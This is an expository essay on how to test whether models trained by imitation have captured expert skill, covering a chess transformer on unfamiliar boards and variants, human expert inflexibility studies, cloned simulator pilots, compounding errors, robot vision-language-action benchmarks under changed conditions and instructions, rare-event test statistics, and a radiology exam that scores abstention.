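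These scores are for models from early 2023 and don't necessarily describe current ones, but later work suggests that the weakness hasn't disappeared. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, cite a study by Malek and colleagues that found leading models often failed on simplified versions of tasks they otherwise did well. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended hypothetical questions and found all of them far from perfect, though better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. Models in that test had to trace the consequences of a changed premise through a long answer, which is related to a rule change but doesn't measure how much of a particular skill survives one.

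### A chess model on unfamiliar boards

A system can follow the rules of a game perfectly and still play it badly. Mészáros and colleagues measured rule-following and quality of play separately, using a chess model with 270 million parameters. It learned from about 525 million positions from games on the website Lichess, each paired with the move that the chess engine Stockfish 16 rated best. The expert here is therefore a program, and the model imitates its choices but not its method. Stockfish searches through possible continuations. The model uses the current board to assign a probability to each move, and nothing in the set-up prevents it from choosing an illegal one.

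Before training, the researchers removed every position with pieces that only a pawn promotion could have produced, such as a third white queen or a second white bishop on squares of the same colour. They used positions like these as tests. They also shuffled the back-rank pieces at the start of a game. Some shuffles were legal starts in Chess960, a variant with random starting positions, and the others broke its restrictions. Finally, they made up boards with 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights, which no normal game would produce.

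| Positions | Legal moves | Matches engine's first choice | Among engine's top three | Among engine's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
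| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The model nearly always moved legally. On the unfamiliar puzzles, it made illegal moves only with pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield their own king from attack. It did this on 4 of the 342 boards that had a pinned piece, so it had mostly learned even this fairly subtle rule.

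The figures for shuffled starts are less impressive. The pawns stand where they always do, so pushing the king's pawn two squares is legal whatever the pieces behind it are, and a program that always opened this way would score 100%. No such fixed move works on the boards full of knights and rooks, so the 90.2% there is better evidence that the model applies the rules to the position it is given.

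The model's legal moves on these boards show that it has learned the existing rules in a form that extends beyond the positions it trained on. They can't show whether it would cope with a change of rules, because the pieces on all these boards move normally. The model also takes no instructions, so nobody could tell it that bishops now move like knights.

### When many moves are good

The quality of the moves is harder to judge. The model's agreement with Stockfish's first choice falls from 56.3% in familiar positions to 22.7% from Chess960 starts, but agreement can be low simply because there are many good moves to choose from. Two excellent players who each pick at random from four equally good moves will agree only 25% of the time.

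The highest possible score on the familiar positions is also below 100%. The model learned from Stockfish 16, which had 50 milliseconds to assess each possible move, but Mészáros and colleagues graded it against the newer Stockfish 17, which searched to a fixed depth, so even a perfect copy of the first engine would sometimes differ from the second.

Accepting any of the engine's top ten moves creates the opposite problem. At the start of a game, only pawns and knights can move. According to Mészáros and colleagues, neither the model nor Stockfish ever advanced a pawn by a single square from the shuffled starts, which leaves at most 12 moves, eight with pawns and four with knights. A system that picked one of the 12 at random would land in Stockfish's top ten 10 times out of 12, or 83% of the time. The model's 88.8% and 84.6% are hardly better. Random picking would match Stockfish's first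 choice about 8% of the time and one of its top three 25% of the time. The model did far better on these measures, at about 23% and 50%, so it had some ability to pick good opening moves.

The puzzles avoid this difficulty because only one move is good at each step, except at a final checkmate, where any mating move counts. The model fully solved 58.8% of the familiar puzzles and 54.7% of those with promoted pieces. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, a gap that small could be chance. The model therefore lost little or no accuracy on positions where first-choice agreement is meaningful.

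The low scores with extra pieces remain hard to interpret. Mészáros and colleagues expect fewer good moves late in a game, which should make agreement easier. But a player with three queens can often win in many ways, and the engine's ranking of these moves may matter very little. On the boards with many knights and rooks, the model seems to have done no better than chance. If such a board offers about 70 legal moves, which is only a rough guess, picking among them at random would give a top-ten score of about 14%, almost exactly what the model achieved.

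### Playing whole games under new rules

Full games were a longer test of the model's strategy. It played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish in both standard chess and Chess960. It also played Horde against versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine built for chess variants. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing every white pawn, while White still wins by checkmate. The researchers also let the model play people and other programs on Lichess.

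| Game | Legal moves | Place among six players | Share of Lichess players with a lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 42.9% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 8.4% |

Small differences in the percentage of legal moves add up over a game. If errors are independent and the model makes 40 moves, it has about a 97% chance of playing a game of standard chess without trying an illegal move, compared with 77% for Chess960 and 19% for Horde.

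Its play also got worse in Chess960. Under the usual Elo formula, its tournament ratings imply that it would take about 66% of the points against the level 2 engine in standard chess and about 33% in Chess960. A lack of memorised openings can't fully explain the drop, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games.

Against opponents on Lichess, however, the model did nearly as well in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also play worse in Chess960, since they rely on familiar patterns and openings, while Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games. If so, the change of rules seems to hurt the model more than it hurts an engine, but about as much as it hurts a person. The researchers couldn't choose the model's opponents, and the people who play Chess960 may differ from those who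 play standard chess, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

The model's failure at Horde is weaker evidence about its skill than it appears from the ratings, because its opponents knew how to win and it had no way of learning that the goal had changed. It still won some games as Black, probably because capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess and is also how Black wins at Horde. These wins don't show that it adapted to the new goal. The paper's text reports 76 of them out of 250, but its table of results allows for at most 45, and 76 appears to be the total for both colours.

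### Experts lose some of their skill too

Wu and colleagues expected people to cope with altered rules if they had enough time, but a few studies of experts give reason for doubt. In 1989, Frensch and Sternberg had experts and novices play bridge against a computer under modified rules. According to *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), deep changes to the game's structure gave the experts more trouble than the novices, while changes to its appearance affected the novices more. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) mentions that the experts found it harder to get used to a changed bidding procedure.

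The experts adapted worse in the sense that they lost more of their usual strength, but they still played the modified game better than the novices. A tester who looked only at the size of the drop would have ranked the novices higher.

Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts aren't experts. This is a reasonable objection to calling experts inflexible, and it applies equally to a model. If a drop in performance under the new rules doesn't show that people lacked the old skill, a similar drop can't show that the model lacked it.

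Tax law offers an example closer to ordinary work, because legislatures do change its rules. *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared students on an introductory tax course with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Both groups read a decided court case and then worked on a new problem. In the first experiment, an analogous case helped a little, and the practitioners benefited no more than the students.

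In two further experiments, the researchers tried to make the lesson of the earlier case easier to apply, in one by changing how people studied it and in the other by supplying several similar cases. This helped the students but, to the researchers' surprise, made the practitioners do worse. The more experienced practitioners accounted for the decline. Marchant and colleagues think the help reminded them of a rule they normally applied without thinking, and that this rule got in the way.

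In Wiley's summary, expert accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply a law they had just read about, which disallowed some standard business deductions. The summary omits the first experiment, in which experience made no difference. The explanation about ingrained rules also came after the results, so it needs its own test. Still, the study is a reason to give everyone the same instructions and examples, since help that benefits a beginner may hinder an expert.

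### Chess players who miss the better move

Bilalić and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on how a familiar answer can block a better one, without changing the rules of chess. They showed strong players a position with two ways to win and asked for the shortest. One was the smothered mate, a well-known pattern that takes five moves, and the other was a less familiar checkmate in three. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

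All the grandmasters found the shorter mate the first time. Many of the others didn't, but every one of them found it once the familiar solution was removed. The researchers gave weaker players only the second version to measure the size of the effect.

| Strong players, with both mates available | Found the short mate | Weaker players, with only the short mate available | Found the short mate |
|---|---|---|---|
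| International masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | Class C | 0% |

The players on the left of each row are about three standard deviations stronger than those on the right, a gap so large that the weaker players would normally have no chance in a game. So the mere presence of a familiar solution lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. Having already studied nearly the same position may have helped the experts solve the second version, but the comparison in the table doesn't depend on this because the weaker players also saw their position for the first time.

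A second experiment with four other problems had similar results. International masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Other experts had predicted that the candidate masters would manage 73%.

Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest players escaped because they have stored a larger number of finely distinguished patterns, so an unusual solution comes to mind quickly even when a familiar one is competing with it. These players didn't look for longer. In the first experiment everyone noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something better, with median times of 7 to 10 seconds whether or not they found it. In the second experiment the strongest players often saw the best move at once. When they didn't, they still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for the candidate masters. In a third experiment, four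 of the five grandmasters solved a strategic problem that was new to everyone, and none of the other players did.

The candidate masters who failed the first problem had the skill to solve it, since they did so a little later. A tester who saw only the first result from a model could conclude that it was repeating a memorised pattern. Testing the model on a second version, with the habitual answer removed, would help to show whether it lacks the skill or whether the habitual answer is blocking it.

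### Comparing the model's drop with an expert's

A drop in score after a rule change is therefore not enough to show imitation. The tester also needs to know how far an expert's score drops, and how well a novice does with the new rule alone. Suppose the tester gives tax experts, first-year students and four models 100 returns under the old law and 100 under the new statute about customer dinners. They all pass the comprehension check, and the old law would give the wrong answer on every return in the second set. The scores are invented.

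| Who took the test | Correct under the old law | Correct under the new law | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Novices | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Model A | 95 | 82 | 13 |
| Model B | 95 | 57 | 38 |
| Model C | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| Model D | 95 | 95 | 0 |

The novices drop least because they had the least to lose. What matters is how much of an expert's lead over a novice survives the change:

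$$L = \frac{M_{\text{new}} - N_{\text{new}}}{M_{\text{old}} - N_{\text{old}}}$$

Here M is the score of the model or the experts, and N is the novices' score. The experts keep 25 points of their 35-point lead over the novices, so their L is 0.71. L is 0.77 for model A, 0.06 for model B, −1 for model C and 1.14 for model D.

Model A loses about as much as the experts do. Its score is 2 points higher than theirs, but with 100 returns each, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so the tester should treat them as equal. The result favours captured competence, because we would not expect a model that had only learned which answers went with which clients to stay so far ahead of the novices when those answers were wrong.

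Model B ends up level with the novices. It can read a statute and apply it as a beginner would, but it has lost the extra ability it showed under the old law. This suggests that the part of its performance that looked expert was surface imitation, though its general ability to follow a written rule seems real.

Model C does much worse than people who know hardly any tax law. The tester should look at its wrong answers. If most of them are what the old law required, the model is still applying the old rule out of habit, even though it can state the new one correctly. Marchant and colleagues found that experts can have the same trouble, but the experts in this example still got 80 returns right, so Model C's result is strong evidence of imitation.

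Model D's performance does not drop. It may have learned the general skill better than the experts, or the new rule may have been in its training data, perhaps because another country has a similar law. A second test with a more unusual invented rule would help distinguish these explanations.

All these verdicts depend on the human scores. If years of allowing the deduction had made the experts overlook the new rule and fall to 57 too, Model B's drop would have matched theirs and would no longer count against it.

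The tester could get further evidence by giving everyone the same few solved returns under the new law and then repeating the test with fresh returns. People who were only following an old habit should improve quickly, as GPT-4 did in base 8 after a single example. A model that has to learn the new answers separately for each kind of client should improve mainly on clients like those in the solved returns.

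## Does the model cope with conditions the demonstrations never showed?

An out-of-distribution test keeps the rules of a task but changes the conditions, such as the weather, the equipment, the layout of the workplace or the starting position. The tester can also disturb the model halfway through a task. For example, a model trained to imitate a pilot flying in calm air could be tested on landing in a crosswind. The laws of flight and the goal are the same, but the aircraft drifts sideways and needs control movements that were never needed in calm air. The model may have learned how to bring an aircraft back into line, or only which movements went with which instrument readings in the demonstrations.

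The tester has to say exactly how the conditions differ from those in the demonstrations, because a description like "bad weather" is too vague. As with a change of rules, practitioners should take the same test for comparison. The model also has to perform the task, usually in a simulator, because a recording can't show where the model's own mistakes would have led.

### Clones of simulator pilots

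In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie (1992) recorded three people who each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator. The plan ran from take-off through a climb and some turns to a landing. The logs included the aircraft's position, speed and angle. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages. For each pilot and stage, a program used the logs to learn a separate decision tree, a set of nested questions about the readings, for each of four controls. The researchers then used the trees as an autopilot in the simulator, and it flew the whole plan, including the landing.

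This is a harder test than held-out accuracy because the autopilot had to deal with the results of its own actions. But it flew the plan it had trained on, so its success is little evidence of how it would handle other conditions. Michie and Camacho (1994), who did related work on cloned pilots in *Building Symbolic Representations of Intuitive Real-Time Skills from Performance Data*, later admitted that the clones lacked robustness. We would expect this from rules that map readings directly to control movements. If a gust lifts the nose to an angle that no pilot logged, a decision tree still outputs a control movement, but no demonstration at that angle supports it.

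Isaac and Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, built a system in which one part learned which goals the pilot set and the other learned how to move the controls to reach them. If a gust changes the plane's rate of climb, for example, the second part can respond to the gap between the actual rate and the desired one, even if that exact combination of readings never appeared in the demonstrations. Their clones flew manoeuvres in turbulence and reused them on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. Suc, Bratko and Sammut (2004), in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, used the pilot's behaviour to constrain a search for a controller, instead of copying each movement. They report that the clones were simpler and more robust than direct copies.

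The new flight path is stronger evidence than the turbulence, because turbulence is a new condition only if the clone's pilot trained in calm air. In both projects, the researchers also supplied some of the structure. The results therefore show that a system built around goals can apply a pilot's skill in more conditions, but not that a clone would learn those goals without help.

### How small mistakes compound

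Suppose a clone has learned only from flights that stayed close to the plan. It turns slightly late, and the aircraft ends up a little to the left of every logged flight. The clone has no examples from that position, so its next action is less reliable, and another mistake takes the aircraft further out.

Let ε be the chance of a mistake on each step while the clone is on course, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, the clone never gets back after its first mistake. It is then still on course after t steps only if it got all t of them right, which has probability (1 − ε)^t. Adding up the chance of being off course at each step gives the expected number of steps off course:

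$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \;=\; T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right]}{\varepsilon}$$

When εT is small, this is roughly εT²/2. The clone has T chances to make its first mistake, and on average half the task remains when it does. If it corrects each mistake immediately, the expected number is only εT. The table uses an error rate of 0.001.

| Steps in the task | Expected steps off course with no recovery | With immediate correction |
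|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 10 |

This clone would match the pilot 99.9% of the time on a held-out test, because the test uses only situations the pilot reached. But if it could not recover from mistakes, the clone would spend, on average, more than a third of a 1,000-step flight off course.

Ross and Bagnell proved a general version in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). If the penalty for each step is at most 1, a clone's total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount of order εT². If the clone can recover, so that each mistake adds only a limited penalty, the excess is of order εT. For instance, if each correction takes ten steps, the clone in the example spends about 10 of its 1,000 steps off course. Both results are upper limits, and most real tasks fall between them. Recovery is also easier in some tasks than in others.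 A stable aircraft tends to level itself after a small disturbance, but a dropped cup has to be picked up.

### Can a clone learn to recover?

Skilled people make few mistakes, so recording more of their work adds few examples of how to recover from them. One remedy is to let the model run and have the expert say what it should do in the situations it reaches, but this takes a lot of the expert's time.

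*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) presents SAILOR, a system designed to do without the expert. It starts from an ordinary cloned policy for a robot arm. It also learns a world model, which predicts what a movement would lead to, and a scoring rule, which rates how closely a situation resembles those the expert reached. SAILOR generates many small changes to the clone's plan, predicts their results, and favours the changes that score best. It then makes the first movement of the corrected plan and plans again.

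SAILOR did better than the clone alone on 12 simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening a door. Jain and colleagues also gave the clone five to ten times as many demonstrations on some tasks. Its success rate stopped rising after about 100 demonstrations, and even with 200, the clone still trailed SAILOR. We would expect this if the extra demonstrations lacked examples of recovery.

SAILOR used no extra human data, but it did practise in the simulator, while the clone learned only from recordings. Practice alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because another method that practised five times as much, without a world model, also did worse than SAILOR. So a clone can fail to recover because of how it was trained, even when the demonstrations contain enough information to learn the task.

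### Mazes with new walls

A test under new conditions is of little use if those conditions are nearly the same as the ones in the demonstrations. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, found this problem in several standard benchmarks. In one of them, MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb a hill. They recorded one successful run and replayed the same actions from 100 new starting positions. Although the replay did not respond to the car's position or speed, it averaged −104.87 points, and the benchmark counts any average above −110 as a solution.

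In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot hops forward, a method that looked up the most similar state in the expert's records and copied the action scored 3,530 points, compared with the expert's 3,536. Block's lookup table would need an impossible amount of storage to carry on a conversation, but a small table that accepts near matches is enough for Hopper.

Their replacement, Labyrinth, generates mazes and checks that no wall layout appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The practitioner being imitated is a program that finds the shortest route. Gavenski and Rodrigues trained clones on pictures of 100 five-by-five mazes and tested them on 100 mazes each from the validation and test sets. The start was always at the lower left and the goal at the upper right.

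| Behavioural clone | Training mazes solved | Validation mazes solved | Test mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| Same network, ten times as much training | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| Larger image network | 100% | 56% | 53% |

The first clone's 2% score may overstate its failure to learn navigation, because it solved only 37% of the mazes it had trained on. A tester should check performance on the training mazes before blaming the new conditions. The same demonstrations produced much better clones with more training or a better network for reading the pictures.

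Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that even the best clone had learned to read the images better without learning how to navigate. The 53% success rate doesn't establish that. The shortest possible route has eight moves, so a clone that gets 92.4% of its moves right and can't recover from mistakes would complete it about 53% of the time. Even the 2% success rate is compatible with getting 61% of moves right. Recovery is hard in this set-up because moving into a wall leaves the picture unchanged, so a clone that always gives the same answer to the same picture will keep walking into the wall.

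A tester can use Labyrinth to separate these explanations, because it allows them to place the agent on any tile and calculate the best move from there. They could then compare the agent's accuracy on the demonstrated routes with its accuracy on tiles that a clone reaches only after a mistake.

### Changing a robot's surroundings

The largest recent tests of this type involve vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations. They often report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in four groups (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to notice.

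Researchers changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Models that scored over 90% on the original tasks fell to 0% under some of these changes. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5, a later version of π0, failed beyond about 0.4. When the positions changed in the Goal tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never did.

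Some of their examples are less convincing. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with nonsense, the arm picked up the bottle as before. This suggests that the model was replaying a learned movement, but neither test has a clear right answer. The demonstrations never showed the arm declining a task, and a person given a nonsense instruction and a familiar bottle might also guess.

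*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on a finer set of changes. The table gives success rates for four of the models.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Main camera moved | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm starts in another pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
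| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting changed | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background changed | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise added | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Objects moved or added | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

The models' original scores are nearly identical, but their weaknesses are quite different. Changing the arm's starting pose is an especially informative test, because the objects and the camera haven't moved and a person would simply reach from a different place. However, neither benchmark includes a human score, and people operating the arm through a displaced camera might also do worse than usual.

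Fei and colleagues then generated over 20,000 more varied demonstrations and continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so most of its earlier failures in that condition came from a lack of suitable examples. However, the 92.8% no longer measures performance in unfamiliar conditions, because the same automated process produced both the new demonstrations and the test. With altered starting poses, the success rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

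Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, with no extra training for the variants. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that scored 98.2% on LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. It reached 96.2% with altered starting poses, one of the worst conditions for the 2025 models, so not every robot that learns from demonstrations has that weakness.

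### Does the robot follow a changed instruction?

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by only about 16 points when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions. Rewording doesn't change the task, so a model that ignores its instructions would lose nothing. The researchers therefore tried a blank instruction, and the model did about as well as before on the Object tasks. When they named a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

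Fei and colleagues go too far in saying that these models tend to ignore language completely. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of deleting the instruction from each group of tasks. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate went from 98.4% to 98.2% on the Object tasks, but from 97.9% to 10.0% on the Goal tasks. The ten Goal tasks all start from the same scene, so without an instruction we would expect the model to get about one in ten right. The model evidently uses the instruction when nothing else in the demonstrations identifies the task. Where each scene had its own task, the picture was enough to identify it, so training did little to make the model use the instruction.

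Fang and colleagues built a test called LIBERO-CF, which keeps familiar scenes but asks for other tasks that are feasible in them. They counted how often the robot arm completed the new task and how often it did the old one instead.

| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
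| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of the new tasks involve objects the models had never handled in the demonstrations, so a model may fail them because it grasps poorly. The last column is stronger evidence against the models, because a robot that tidies away the wrong object has not done what the user asked.

The model may also have had some skill that the old task kept it from showing. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from 15 of the scenes and repeated the same new instructions, average success rose from 20% to 40%. Similarly, chess players found a shorter checkmate only after the familiar one was gone. But removing an object also makes a scene less crowded, which may itself have raised success. The testers could have checked for this by removing an unrelated object instead.

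### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a model trained to imitate expert pilots crashes in a crosswind. It may not have learned to land in one, it may have learned but be unable to recover from its first small mistake, or it may misjudge the runway's position. To tell these faults apart, the engineer can have an expert land in the same wind and compare the model's next action with the expert's at points along the expert's path. The engineer can also start the model slightly off that path to test recovery, or give it the runway's true position to see whether it then lands safely.

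| Fault | Action on the expert's path | Action after starting off the path | Action with the true position supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Missing recovery data | Right | Wrong | Right on the path, wrong off it |
| Perception fault | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The table assumes each model has only one fault, but real models can have several. Supplying the true position can also be difficult, because a network that takes only images has no input for coordinates, and retraining it to accept them produces a different clone.

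Starting from a chosen state is easier in a simulator. Jain and colleagues let their basic clone run until it failed, reset the scene to a moment before failure was certain, and handed control to SAILOR. In the examples they show, SAILOR completed the task, so the task was still achievable from that state. Restarting the clone several times from the same state would also help show whether its failure was bad luck.

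In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a perception fault in robots that reach for an object's old position. They swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models went almost exclusively to the old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

They then examined attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different parts of its input. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention that linked the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. π0's attention didn't shift to the new position. So π0 seems to fail at perception, while π0.5 often locates the object but reaches elsewhere.

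A network can attend to information without using it, so Zhang and colleagues also blocked two of π0.5's internal routes. In one, the instruction affects how the network processes the image, and the image then affects the movement. In the other, the instruction affects the movement directly. Excluding ambiguous cases, the model made 29 successful reaches out of 200 with neither route blocked. Blocking the route through the image reduced these to 0, and blocking the direct route raised them to 64. The model was using what it saw, but the direct route often sent the arm to the place the model had learned. With the objects in their usual positions, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts.

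Strengthening the first route and suppressing the second, without retraining, raised π0.5's success on the Object tasks with swapped positions from 16.6% to 40.8%. At least some of its failures therefore came from not using a skill it already had. This diagnosis is incomplete, because the arm still missed the moved object in most attempts when the direct route was blocked, and the blocking tests covered only five tasks.

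### How far a pass extends

A good score under new conditions is evidence about the range of conditions tested. LIBERO-Plus, for example, moves the camera to at most twice its original distance. A model that succeeds throughout that range will probably succeed at 1.8 times the original distance, but the test gives little reason to trust it at four times.

An average over many conditions can also hide a serious weakness. *ΔWAM* reports that a version of π0.5 scored 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus as a whole. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of two objects in the Object tasks, π0.5 succeeded only 16.6% of the time. The two versions may differ in their training, but a buyer who saw only the overall score would not expect such a low result.

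Two changes in conditions can lower a model's success rate more than their separate effects predict. If a model keeps 80% of its original success rate when the camera moves and 70% when the lights dim, it should keep 56% under both, provided the effects are independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per pair, and consistently found lower success than independence predicts. A cloned pilot that has passed separate tests in a crosswind and with a heavy load therefore still needs a test with both.

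## Does the model notice rare events and anomalies?

An autopilot cloned from 1,000 routine flights may handle crosswinds and heavy loads well and still crash when its engine stops. If no engine stopped during those flights, the logs contain no response to engine failure for the clone to copy. The pilot who flew those flights could still cope, because she understands how an aircraft glides and has practised the emergency. A rare-event test compares her response with the clone's.

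Rare events are a good test of whether a model has captured expert competence or only imitates its surface, because habits copied from ordinary cases are often wrong in rare ones. In the logs, pilots hold the nose up and climb just after take-off. If the engine stops then, the pilot has to lower the nose promptly, or the aircraft will lose the speed it needs to fly.

Neither passing nor failing such a test is conclusive. A language model that describes an emergency drill correctly may only be recalling it from a flight manual. A clone trained on the pilot's flight logs that crashes in an emergency lacks this part of the pilot's competence but may have captured the rest. The pilot learned the drill in training sessions that the logs don't include, and the clone wouldn't necessarily have learned it by becoming skilled at routine flying.

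### Noticing, reporting and acting

To respond well to an engine failure, an autopilot has to detect that something is abnormal, report it or hand over to a person, and take the right action. The tester should score these three abilities separately, because a model can have one without the others. An autopilot that lowers the nose whenever the airspeed drops would do the right thing at first without detecting that the engine had stopped, and might then try to carry on to its destination. Another might sound the alarm but keep climbing.

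The test also needs ordinary flights, to catch an autopilot that always sounds the alarm. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when the event is rare. Suppose engines fail on one flight in 10,000, and the autopilot sounds the alarm on 99% of those flights and 1% of the others. In a million flights, it would sound 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, and crews would soon learn to ignore it.

### How many trials are enough?

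Suppose a model passes n independent trials of an event without a single failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this happening is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table shows how many ordinary cases a tester would have to collect, on average, to find enough examples of an event that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

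| Events the model handled without failure | 95% upper bound on its failure rate | Ordinary cases needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 100,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million |

If an event occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases on average, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen cases has a 37% chance of not including it. A model that fails every time the event occurs could then score 100%.

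These bounds assume no failed trials. One failed trial in 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The trials also have to be independent. Replaying the same engine failure 300 times, on the same runway and at the same height, is closer to one trial than to 300.

### Ways to avoid the wait

Testers can insert an anomaly into an ordinary case by hand. This takes little effort and they know the right answer in advance, but they can only insert anomalies they have thought of, and the edit may look artificial.

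Testers can also run a simulator in which rare events occur often. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, describes a simulator that generates realistic camera images and readings from lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. In one example, the simulation follows a real event, then switches to generated images while the car evades a vehicle going the wrong way.

To turn simulated results into a failure rate for ordinary use, the tester has to weight each event by how often it really happens. If event k occurs in a fraction pₖ of real cases and the model fails a fraction fₖ of its simulated versions, the overall rate of failures from the listed events is

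$$F = \sum_k p_k f_k$$

provided that no case contains two of the events. Suppose engine failures happen on one flight in 10,000 and the autopilot mishandles 2% of them, while bird strikes happen on one flight in 2,000 and it mishandles 0.5%. The two events then cause 2 and 2.5 failures per million flights, for a total of 4.5. The estimate is only as good as the simulator and the real frequencies the tester puts in, and it leaves out every event that nobody listed.

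A third approach is to search for failures with a program that keeps changing the situation until the model makes a mistake. This can find problems nobody imagined. But because the search selects situations in which the model fails, the share of failures among its results doesn't show how often the model fails in use. For example, 500 crashes found this way may all be variations of an event that happens once a century.

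### Hard X-rays and the option to say "I don't know"

Radiologists at Ashoka University in India built a test of difficult medical images that now scores abstention as well as diagnosis. Its first version, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), had 50 cases. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that the newer model scored 51% on the same cases. Its lead over the trainees was three cases out of 50. It averaged 57% over three further runs with a setting that allowed more reasoning, which makes the claim in the title more believable.

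The revised version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases. Test-takers rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know" instead. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer given with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of 16 models scored 758.

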